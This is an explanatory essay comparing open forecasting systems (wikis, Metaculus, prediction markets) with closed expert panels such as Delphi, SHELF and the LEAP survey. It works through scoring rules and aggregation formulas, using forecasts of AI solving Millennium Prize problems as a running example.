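# Open Forecasting and Closed Expert Panels on Fast-Moving Technology

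## What separates an open forecast from a closed panel

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will reach some level of ability or use, and what will follow. Governments and companies use these estimates to plan. Because nobody knows everything about a new field, organisers usually pool many people's judgments, in one of two broad ways. In open forecasting, anyone may contribute, and the combined forecast is usually public. Examples include wikis, forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a closed panel, an organiser chooses the members and questions them by a set procedure, which researchers call expert elicitation.

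### One question, two kinds of answer

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven hard problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Open forecasters and closed expert panels both predicted whether AI would solve another.

The closed answer comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 members are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median forecast of the 277 experts who took part was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The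 institute also published the experts' reasons and the wide spread of their forecasts. For 2030, the highest quarter of forecasts were at least 50% and the lowest quarter were 10% or less. High forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Low forecasters stressed that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

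The open answers look different. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* who would solve the next problem first, not when. Around November 2025, the question's 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a contract on the play-money market Manifold, set a deadline of the end of 2027, and 117 traders had brought its price to 27%. Readers have to go through the comments to find reasons.

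The LEAP experts gave their event a 10% chance and the Manifold traders gave theirs 27%, even though the experts' event was easier to satisfy. The Manifold contract required AI to solve the problem, whereas LEAP also accepted substantial help from AI. Timing may explain part of the gap, since prices move with the news. How the experts read the question may explain another part. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and treated the early dates as almost impossible for that reason alone.

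Someone has also copied a LEAP question word for word onto an open market, which removes the difference in wording. The question is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the expert median was 18%. The probabilities on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* put the midpoint between 20% and 25%. The two figures are close, but only five people had traded, and they could see the panel's results at the top of the page.

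### Probabilities, resolution and scores

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event, from 0 to 100%. To judge it, somebody must first decide whether the event happened, using criteria fixed in advance. Forecasters call this step resolution.

The Millennium question shows how much depends on those criteria. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A team at OpenAI proved that the equations for the motion of fluids break down, or "blow up", in some cases. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations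 behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the day after the announcement.

AI has done what the forecasters were asked about, but the question resolves only if LEAP's criteria are met. The Clay institute must credibly report that a solution exists, found by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI help. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must then agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably out of reach without it. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) addresses the Riemann announcement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), formal verification alone does not meet the institute's prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. A contract on the award of the prize can therefore resolve differently from a contract on the solution.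 Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists an award contract that pays only if the institute announces an award before 2028. The prize has a two-year wait, so no proof from the autumn of 2026 can meet that date.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for resolved questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 on each question.

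The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. Saying so costs, on average, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive costs nothing when the event happens and a full 1 when it does not, which averages 0.30. In general, a person who believes p and states q should expect to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the part that no honesty can remove. It reaches 0.25 for a coin toss and shrinks towards zero for near-certainties, so a forecaster can earn a fine average by sticking to easy questions. A comparison between two methods is fair only if both answered the same ones.

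Calibration, a separate virtue, is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. When a calibrated forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about seventy of them. A single question can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the institute resolves its 2027 question as a yes, the expert median of 10% will score 0.81, close to the worst possible score. But even when a panel is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen, so it takes many resolved questions to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

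### Five settings

"Open" and "closed" each cover five design choices that an organiser can set separately: who may enter, what contributors see of each other, what they gain from being accurate, how the organiser combines their answers, and how often they revise them. The table gives the typical arrangement for five common designs.

| Design | Who may enter | What contributors see | Gain from accuracy | How answers combine | Revision |
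|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Anyone | The whole shared text and its history | None, beyond reputation | Contributors edit one shared version | At any time |
| Forecasting website | Anyone with an account | Usually the group forecast and comments | Scores and rankings, sometimes prizes | By formula | At any time until closing |
| Prediction market | Anyone able to trade | The current price | Real or play money | Through the price | At any time until closing |
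| Delphi panel | Invited experts | An anonymous summary between rounds | Usually none | Usually the median of the last round | Once per round |
| One-off expert survey | Invited experts | Nothing | Usually none | Median or average | Never |

LEAP fits none of these rows exactly. The institute invites members from lists of about 4,000 names, which it compiled from citation counts, conference papers, company staff and policy organisations, plus people whom invitees recommended. Members answer a new survey roughly every month. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can also win accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. Such prizes are more typical of an open tournament than of an expert survey.

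Choosing whom to invite does not give the organiser full control over who answers, either. Murphy and colleagues report that 18% of the people they invited worked at top AI labs, but only 8% of those who responded did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list barely changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, this closed panel was subject to self-selection, a weakness one would expect of a public website.

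The two designs differ more sharply in how often forecasts change. Before the 27% above, the Manifold contract on the Millennium problems traded at 24%, with 86 traders, on its own page, and at 40% in a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*. LEAP mostly asks its members new questions. They first updated an answer from the opening survey in the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Readers will often have to wait to learn what a panel thinks after a surprising week.

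Open forecasts and closed panels each have drawbacks. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, compared Delphi with prediction markets and found that markets run continuously and give people a motive to reveal what they believe. Markets also need many participants and an outcome clear enough to pay out on, and they make confidentiality hard to maintain. Delphi is cheap, works for nearly any question, and produces reasons along with numbers, though panellists may shift their answers towards the group's. This trade-off matters for AI because some of the questions governments care about most have no clear outcome to trade on.

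### Experts, amateurs and superforecasters

Open and closed systems differ in how they recruit and question people, not in whether those people are experts or amateurs. A number theorist can trade on Manifold, which is open, and LEAP, a closed panel, surveys about 1,400 members of the public alongside its experts. Confusing the two distinctions leads readers to mistake a result about experts for one about panels.

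Superforecasters are the clearest case of people who move from open forecasting to closed panels. The name comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the early 2010s. Volunteers gave probabilities on geopolitical questions, and those who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year became superforecasters. Later studies found that they stayed accurate over several years, so luck does not explain their scores. People can also qualify by doing well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Good Judgment Inc., which runs the site, keeps the list of superforecasters, and LEAP recruited its 60 from that list.

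Superforecasters qualify through a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, rather than professional knowledge of AI. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each early LEAP survey, compared with 44 for the median expert. Superforecasters, experts and the public gave similar answers to the Millennium question. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved US medicines in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

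### Where the methods came from

Closed panels are the older tradition in technology forecasting. The field dates back to work at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in the years after the Second World War. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Prediction markets are older than Delphi, as Green and colleagues note, but had fallen out of favour. Around 1990 Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed reviving them as "idea futures", markets in disputed claims about science and technology.

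The web made it easy to open forecasting to anyone. *Popular Science* magazine ran a play-money market in technology predictions from June 2007 to May 2009, with more than 37,000 users at its peak, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The council's committee, which was advising US defence agencies, distinguished "expert sourcing" from "crowd sourcing" and found no single best method, but it favoured openness, partly because forecasters who seek out established experts tend to miss the young researchers and entrepreneurs who create much new technology. The IARPA tournament followed, then Metaculus in 2015 and Manifold some years later.

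### Why fast-moving technology is hard to forecast

A forecaster usually starts from how often similar things have happened, but a new technology may have almost no similar cases. The National Research Council's committee warned that forecasts based only on past data lean towards gradual change and leave their users open to surprise. The LEAP forecasters who gave low estimates had reasoned from one solved problem in 25 years. That was a sensible starting point, but two more problems were then solved within three months.

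Much of the relevant knowledge also sits inside companies. In 2025 the DeepMind chief was optimistic, while the president of the Clay institute said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Outsiders could compare these views but could not use them to check what unreleased models could do. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and LEAP's summary of each side's reasons does not mention the company.

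Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A question about a benchmark score in 2030 can therefore become uninformative long before 2030. The review also finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration. It places prediction markets' central estimates for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey it cites has a median of 2047, but for a stricter target, machines that outperform humans at every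 task. The gap between those dates reflects both disagreement and different definitions, and neither forecast can be scored yet.

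## How open systems combine contributions

Open forecasting systems need a way to combine hundreds of views into one. Wikis do this through editing, prediction polls such as Metaculus use a formula, and prediction markets use the price. The choice of method matters because the same five opinions can yield a forecast of 70% or 85%, depending only on the arithmetic used to combine them.

### Editing a shared forecast

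A wiki page holds one current version of a text, which any contributor can change. Suppose the page says that the first commercial fusion plant will open in 2040, and a newcomer thinks 2050 is more realistic. The newcomer changes the date, adds a reason and saves the page. The software keeps the old version in the page's history, so anyone who objects can restore it. If two people keep undoing each other's edits, they can discuss the dispute on a separate page, and an administrator may lock the text until they agree. The forecast is the date the last editor left on the page, with no formula to combine different estimates, and it is settled when people stop changing it.

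Editing a shared page works better for reasons than for numbers. Contributors can improve an argument by correcting a mistake or adding an overlooked case. But if one person expects 2040 and another expects 2050, the page can't include both dates unless it gives more than one forecast. If one of them stops arguing, the other's date stays, and a reader who doesn't check the edit history can't tell whether fifty people accept it or one stubborn person defends it.

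Several of the known forecasting wikis come from intelligence work. The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the government, invited a class at Mercyhurst College to prepare an estimate on global disease, according to Route Fifty's *NIC sponsors wiki on global disease* (2007). The students had to judge how chronic and infectious diseases would affect US national interests over the next 10 to 15 years. In ten weeks, 26 students wrote more than 1,000 pages covering every country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Intelligence Council Sponsors Wiki on Global Disease*. The Federation's *Non-State Actors in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes an unofficial five-year estimate that the college's students produced later. The intelligence agencies also had their own wiki, Intellipedia. By October 2006 it had 28,000 pages and 3,600 users, and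 officials said analysts were using it to coordinate a national estimate on Nigeria, according to The Signpost (2006), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors.

None of these cases was fully open. A college class or government staff wrote the forecasts, so the cases show that closed groups can write forecasts with wiki software, but not what happens when strangers do.

They also don't show whether the forecasts were accurate. The disease estimate's horizon ended between 2017 and 2022, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would make an excellent test, but no accuracy score appears to exist for it or for forecasts from any other true forecasting wiki. Part of the difficulty is that prose is hard to score. Delta Scan, a British government project that gathered the views of more than 250 experts partly through wikis, forecast that radio tags for tracking objects would "probably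 be widely used" by 2015. The forecast, which the National Research Council reproduces, has a clear date, but computing a Brier score for it requires deciding what probability "probably" stands for and how many users count as "widely".

People who favour wikis usually point to Wikipedia, which the National Research Council cited in 2010 as proof that the public can produce high-quality content. Wikipedia is the nearest large example, but it is weak evidence for forecasting because its editors can check a disputed fact in a published source, and no source can settle a disagreement about 2040. Editors with opposing politics may well improve a page, since each side has a motive to check the other's sources, but this improves the account of the present more reliably than the estimate of the future.

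TechCast, which William Halal launched at George Washington University in 1998, avoids the problem by separating the text from the numbers. According to the National Research Council, an administrator picks a technology and writes a wiki page of key events, data and trends. A hundred experts then each estimate when the technology will be adopted and how large its market will be, and rate their confidence in their answers. They can comment on each other's predictions, but the software pools their separate estimates, as in a poll, and updates the combined forecast after every entry. By 2010, TechCast had produced forecasts in 70 technology areas.

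### Pooling stated probabilities

A prediction poll combines everyone's forecasts with a formula. Suppose five people give an event chances of 60, 70, 70, 80 and 90%. The mean is 74%, and the median, the middle answer, is 70%.

A less familiar formula uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A chance of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. To find the geometric mean of the odds, one multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. It is easier to average their logarithms, the log odds:

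log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The five log odds are 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, and their average is 1.14. That converts back to odds of about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. Some forecasters then "extremize" the result, pushing it away from 50% by multiplying the log odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 1.5 here gives about 85%.

The formulas differ most in how they treat a confident outlier. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the most confident person says 99% instead of 90%.

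| Formula | 60, 70, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 70, 70, 80, 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Mean | 74% | 76% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 76% | 83% |
| The same, log odds × 1.5 | 85% | 92% |

Raising a forecast by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, moves the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, which requires far stronger evidence. The geometric mean of the odds rightly moves a long way if the fifth person has inside knowledge, but the median is safer if that person is a stranger who tends to give high numbers. On an open website, it is hard to tell which kind of person made the forecast. A website that uses odds also has to cap extreme forecasts, because a single forecast of 100% has infinite odds and pulls the geometric mean to 100% regardless of the other forecasts.

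For rare events, the formula used to combine forecasts can change the result tenfold. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance and another gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 2.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.7%. If the second forecaster says 1 in 100,000 instead, the mean stays at about 2.5%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.07%. The mean of such forecasts mostly reflects the view of the more worried forecaster.

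Working with odds also has a theoretical advantage. If all five people agree that a piece of news should double the odds, doubling each person's odds and then pooling gives the same answer, 86%, as pooling first and then doubling. With the mean, the order matters, although in this example the two answers differ by less than half a percentage point.

Extremizing is harder to justify. The best argument for it is that forecasters may hold different evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that moves them to 70%, someone with both clues would multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4) and arrive at 84%. Any average of the two forecasts gives 70%. But if both people had found the same clue, 70% would be right, and anything higher would count the clue twice. Choosing the multiplier therefore means guessing how much of the group's evidence overlaps, and people who read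 the same news share a lot of it.

Guessing the wrong multiplier can make a forecast less accurate. Under the Brier score, moving from 76% to 85% improves the expected score only if events of this kind happen more than about 80% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Organisers can estimate the best multiplier when they have hundreds of resolved questions, but they rarely have that many on new technology.

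Even a plain average may capture most of the benefit of pooling forecasts. Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012) compared pooling methods in *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, using forecasts of 1,319 American football games from a public internet contest. The contest used a version of the Brier score in which higher was better and answering 50% every time earned zero. The median participant finished below zero in all five seasons, while the plain average of the participants' forecasts scored around 3,000 points a season.

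None of the machine-learning methods consistently picked more winners than that average, though a few gave somewhat better probabilities. The most reliable of these estimated how erratic each person was and gave the erratic ones less weight. Football is well suited to such methods because each season has about 250 similar games, and the result of each is known within days. A forecaster of AI or fusion may wait years for a single result, so there is little data for calculating anyone's weight.

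### How Metaculus computes its forecast

Metaculus uses a median that favours recent forecasts. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person and ranks them from oldest to newest. The weight of the nth forecast is proportional to e^√n. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half the total weight. A dozen people who react to the news can therefore shift the group's forecast substantially, even if the other 88 never update theirs.

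Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime, or one year on a ten-year question, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Withdrawals can change the combined forecast even when nobody has changed their mind. In a worked example on the site, which leaves out the recency weights, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

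The scoring encourages people to stay. Alex keeps a forecast in place for all five days of the example and earns points each day, while Bailey stops earning points after leaving. Bots may forecast too, but the site excludes them from the group forecast by default. It also hides the group forecast for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It applied track-record weighting on a large scale, using a statistical model to adjust and weight each person's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the simpler community forecast. One year's scores don't prove that track records are useless, and a recency-weighted median is hard to beat, since the people who keep updating may also be the most careful. But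 0.001 is a small improvement for a formula that readers can't check by hand.

### Turning trades into a probability

Many prediction markets use an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, as stock exchanges do. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a fusion plant opens by 2040. One trader offers to buy it at 55 cents and another offers to sell at 62. Nothing happens until somebody accepts an offer or posts a better one. If a newcomer pays 62 cents, that becomes the latest price, and onlookers read it as a 62% chance that the plant will open by then. This works when there are many traders, but on a technical question that interests twenty people, the gap between the best offers can stay wide for weeks, and the latest price may be a month old.

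Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule removes the need for a partner. A computer program, the market maker, stands ready to buy or sell at any time, at prices that it calculates from past trades. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the number of contracts that traders hold on each possible outcome. The program computes a total cost

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …),

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a contract on outcome i, which is also the market's probability for it, is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets. The sponsor chooses the constant b, which determines how far a given purchase moves the price.

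For a yes-or-no question with b = 100, both quantities start at zero, so the price starts at 50% and C at 100 ln 2, or about 69. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 70%. That takes 100 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85, contracts and raises C to about 120, so the trader pays about 51 units. The contracts pay 85 units if the event happens, for a profit of about 34, and nothing if it doesn't, for a loss of about 51.

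Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) state the same rule more compactly in *SciCast*: whoever moves the probability of an outcome from p to x gains b ln(x/p) if that outcome occurs. The market maker therefore works as a proper scoring rule. The trader who believes 70% can expect to earn about 8.2 units by moving the price to exactly 70%, compared with 6.1 for stopping at 60% and 5.4 for going to 80%. As under the Brier score, honest reporting gives the best expected result, but traders earn only by improving on the price they find.

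The sponsor covers the cost. If the market opens with all N outcomes equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b ln N, which here is 69 units. Raising b to 1,000 multiplies every figure in the example by ten. Prices become steadier and more expensive to distort, but the sponsor must put up more money.

### What a price can and cannot add

A market can sometimes find an answer that no averaging formula could. In *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, Osipov and Osipov (2022) give an example with three possible outcomes, which one can picture as three companies, X, Y and Z, one of which has won a contract. One expert has learned that Y didn't win, and another has learned that Z didn't. Together these facts show that X won, but each expert alone is left with two candidates and gives X a 50% chance. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds all give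 50% too, and extremizing doesn't change that because the log odds are zero.

Now suppose the experts trade in rounds and after each round see a price, which in this model equals the average of their beliefs. The first price is 50%. Each expert can reason that if Y had won, the person who knew about Y would have given X no chance, and the price would have been 25%. The same reasoning applies to Z. A price of 50% therefore rules out both, and in the second round both experts are certain of X.

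The trick works only because each expert knows what sort of information the other has. Strangers on an open website rarely know that about each other. Osipov and Osipov also point to evidence that prices can fail to combine information when traders have no other way to communicate, and they note that the final price doesn't show outsiders the reasons behind it. They propose a play-money market, still theoretical, that pays out by a random draw, with the final price as the probability. Traders would profit by persuading others, so they would have a motive to publish their evidence. The market could also settle questions that never get a clear answer, although the result would then depend on what persuades people.

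Market prices also give some people's forecasts more weight than others. Dani and colleagues averaged the football forecasts and also fed them into a simulated market. When traders became more cautious as their money ran low, the price was the average of their forecasts weighted by wealth. Accurate traders grew richer and counted for more in later rounds, so the market weighted forecasters by track record without anyone having to design the weights. A trader who claimed certainty bet everything, and a single mistake removed that trader for good. In real markets, wealth is a less reliable sign of forecasting accuracy because people also bring money they made elsewhere.

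A combinatorial market links related questions, such as whether Amazon will deliver a package by drone before a deadline and whether regulators will allow such flights. A trader may have no opinion about the regulators but believe that delivery is 70% likely if they allow the flights and 30% likely if they refuse. The trader can bet on either of these conditional probabilities, and the market cancels the bet if its condition is not met.

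Conditional bets create two practical problems. The first is how much to set aside for losses. If the current price for delivery is 50% and b is 100, each of the two conditional bets could lose 51 units. A simple accounting system would set aside 102, but 51 is enough because the regulators can't both agree and refuse, so only one bet can count. The larger problem is the number of combinations, which doubles with every extra yes-or-no question, so 20 questions produce more than a million. Laskey and colleagues handled this in SciCast, a science and technology market with about 800 questions, by storing probabilities for small clusters of linked questions. When one question resolves, the software also updates the probabilities of those connected to it. This is useful for a fast-moving technology because the software can correct a dozen forecasts after one piece of news, before anybody trades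 on them.

### The 2010 case for a persistent open system

Polls and markets only work once somebody has thought of the question. The National Research Council committee that advised US defence agencies in 2010 was more worried about technologies nobody was asking about. It wanted forecasters to look at the tail of the probability distribution, at unlikely developments that people tend to ignore. To help them do this, it recommended a system that was open, so anyone could contribute, and persistent, so the forecast continually took in new information.

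The committee argued that no single group has the people, money or imagination to think of every disruptive possibility. A broad public would produce more alternative futures, and more extreme ones. A forecast that experts write only once also leaves out any signal that appears after they finish. The National Research Council noted that many advanced technologies now reach consumers before the military, which gives the public a view that defence specialists lack.

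The National Research Council committee wanted to include experts. It cited research suggesting that experts judge the importance of a new signal better than novices do, and other research suggesting that they don't necessarily forecast better than a crowd. Specialists may also miss a solution from a neighbouring field. The committee believed that a blend of experts and a crowd would do best, but it had no direct comparison to support this.

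An open site attracts noise, and the committee listed several remedies. Operators can admit only people they have screened, which suits a narrow topic. They can leave the site open and filter contributors by reputation, expertise or credentials. They can also appoint staff or volunteer experts to moderate the discussion and add to the forecasts. The committee also warned that monetary rewards may work less well than personal ties in cultures where people share information mainly within their own group.

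The public and the experts would then work in a loop. Members of the public propose futures and post early signs of change. Experts refine the most important proposals and return their results to the open site for another round. The National Academies' *Analysis and Final Thoughts*, from the committee's second report, gives the example of army transport that needs no petrol. Experts work backwards from that imagined future, listing the inventions, prices and regulations it would require. They set aside any scenario that breaks a law of physics, unless a later breakthrough gives reason to reconsider it. The remaining steps become signposts that the system monitors. The committee was wary of letting users vote on scenarios, because popular ideas would crowd out the odd ones it was looking for.

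The three existing systems that the National Research Council examined gave this plan little support. TechCast was easy to use and always current, but its administrators chose the topics and the public had no part in it. Delta Scan condensed experts' views into 100 papers on the next 50 years. Anyone could read them, but only experts had contributed, and nobody had updated the system since 2006. The Council's committee found the results insightful but "not particularly surprising", which was a serious fault because the system was meant to warn of developments people didn't expect.

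X2, later renamed Signtific, came closest to the committee's ideal. For this project, the Institute for the Future, a US forecasting organisation, combined expert workshops, a wiki-based website and online role-playing games that anyone could join. One game drew 7,000 players. The institute invited 235 experts to the website, where participants had posted 697 signals and 262 forecasts by November 2008. One forecast read "Soft technology will be a protagonist for innovations in the twenty-first century", which no event could prove wrong. So few people took part in each forecast that the National Research Council saw no way to calculate meaningful probabilities.

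By its second report, the committee had received X2's output and found it "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies, according to the National Academies. The committee had hoped to test whether younger researchers and entrepreneurs would foresee different things from established experts, but the data were too sparse, and the operators hadn't recorded which region or culture each entry came from. This was a failure of record-keeping and participation more than evidence against openness. Still, the committee got no support for its argument from X2, the most open of the three systems and the one that might have provided it.

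The committee's standard of success helps to explain why it continued. It judged a system by whether its scenarios reduced surprise and led to useful action, and said that a system whose scenarios all came true would have failed because it hadn't been imaginative enough. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the system almost impossible to score. People earn good Brier scores by giving unlikely events low probabilities, whereas the committee wanted people to think of those events at all. An organisation could sensibly use an open site to collect possibilities and a poll or market to estimate their probabilities.

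The final plan was partly closed. The National Academies recommended that defence and intelligence agencies consider having an independent non-profit organisation run the public platform, with a separate internal team for secret or sensitive scenarios. Outsiders would supply ideas, and the internal team would decide which ideas mattered to the agencies. The committee estimated that a first version would cost $5 million to $10 million to build and maintain.

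## How closed panels question experts and combine their answers

Open systems accept forecasts from anyone who takes part and rely on a formula to limit the effect of bad ones. The organisers of a closed panel do more in advance, choosing the experts and teaching them to express uncertainty. They then question the experts, usually show them each other's answers, question them again, and combine the results. The best-known procedures are Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and how the organiser reaches a final answer.

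### Choosing and preparing the experts

Most panels are small. Green and colleagues say that Delphi needs only 5 to 20 experts, and Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, put the useful size at 5 to 12, with little gained by adding more. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and the esteem of peers rarely identify the person who will do best, so they favour a varied group, whose errors are more likely to cancel out. Eminent experts do help to convince audiences, however. Green and colleagues report that audiences doubted one survey on food-borne illness in the US until they saw the list of experts.

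Organisers should first test their questions on one or two specialists who won't sit on the panel. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider this essential because almost every first draft contains ambiguities. Experts also need practice at stating how unsure they are. Some trainers use questions about the weather so that the subject doesn't distract anyone.

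### Asking for a range

Each expert states a probability for a yes-or-no event and usually gives quantiles for a quantity such as a cost or a date. An expert asked when the first commercial fusion plant will open might give 2035, 2045 and 2070 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This expert sees a 5% chance that the plant opens before 2035, a 50% chance that it opens before 2045 (the median), and a 5% chance that it opens after 2070. The range from 2035 to 2070 is a 90% interval.

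Experts need some time to get used to giving quantiles. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero implies a one-in-twenty chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. Facilitators have to talk experts through such cases or adjust the numbers slightly afterwards.

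Overconfidence is a more serious problem. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 answers of this kind from 526 experts to questions whose true values were known. The true values fell too often at the extremes of the experts' distributions, so the intervals were generally too narrow.

Users of the IDEA protocol often ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, and then how confident the expert is that the interval contains the truth. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format produces less overconfidence than asking for fixed quantiles. If the answers are 20, 40, 30 and 60%, the analyst gets a 90% interval by multiplying the distance from each bound to the best estimate by 90/60, which gives 15 to 45. This adjustment is crude because the analyst hasn't asked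 the expert whether 15 to 45 sounds right.

### Feedback and second answers

Between Delphi rounds, experts see an anonymous summary that typically gives the median answer, the range of the middle half of the answers, and people's reasons. The organiser usually stops after two or three rounds. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and either can change position without losing face. The famous researcher's argument may still persuade the panel, but only on its merits.

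Delphi does much less to reduce overconfidence. Answers tend to move closer together between rounds, and a reader can mistake this agreement for certainty. Green and colleagues recommend the method warmly but concede that with a misinformed panel it will "add only confidence to their ignorance". They describe a study in which most panellists thought support for higher education was good for economic growth and a few thought it was bad. The organisers should have looked this up in the research literature. Panellists also have to trust the summary, which an organiser could falsify.

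Some versions of Delphi are faster. In a mini-Delphi, people at a meeting write down estimates, discuss them, and write down new ones. Real-Time Delphi replaces the rounds with a website that continuously updates the group's answer and lets experts revise their own at any time. This is similar to a Metaculus question, except that only invited people can take part.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and give a private first answer. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them, by email or in person, before giving a private second answer. The organiser averages the second answers, usually with equal weights. The discussion lets experts share evidence and discover whether they had read the question differently, but they don't have to agree. A forceful speaker can still persuade others, though each expert gives their own answer privately.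 The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also mixed private forecasts with team discussion.

The Sheffield method, SHELF, aims for agreement. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed it for a small workshop with a trained facilitator. The experts read the same file of evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles, which split the probability into four equal parts. The facilitator plots the resulting curves side by side and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. The facilitator reads back what the curve implies, for example a 10% chance of a fusion plant before 2035, and adjusts the curve until the group accepts it.

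Imagining an outside observer lets the experts keep their own views, and starting with the range discourages them from anchoring on a central number. But SHELF depends more on its facilitator than the other methods do. Hanea and Nane list halo effects and dominating personalities among the drawbacks of putting experts in one room, and SHELF takes its final answer from such a meeting. The experts' private first answers at least let the facilitator see whose view has been lost.

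In a plain expert survey, nobody can dominate the others because respondents never meet. But they also never learn that they have misread a question or missed evidence, and most surveys offer no training against overconfidence. A survey can reach hundreds of people for the price of a workshop. LEAP is essentially a survey with accuracy prizes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against mailing out questionnaires to measure uncertainty.

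### Averaging ranges

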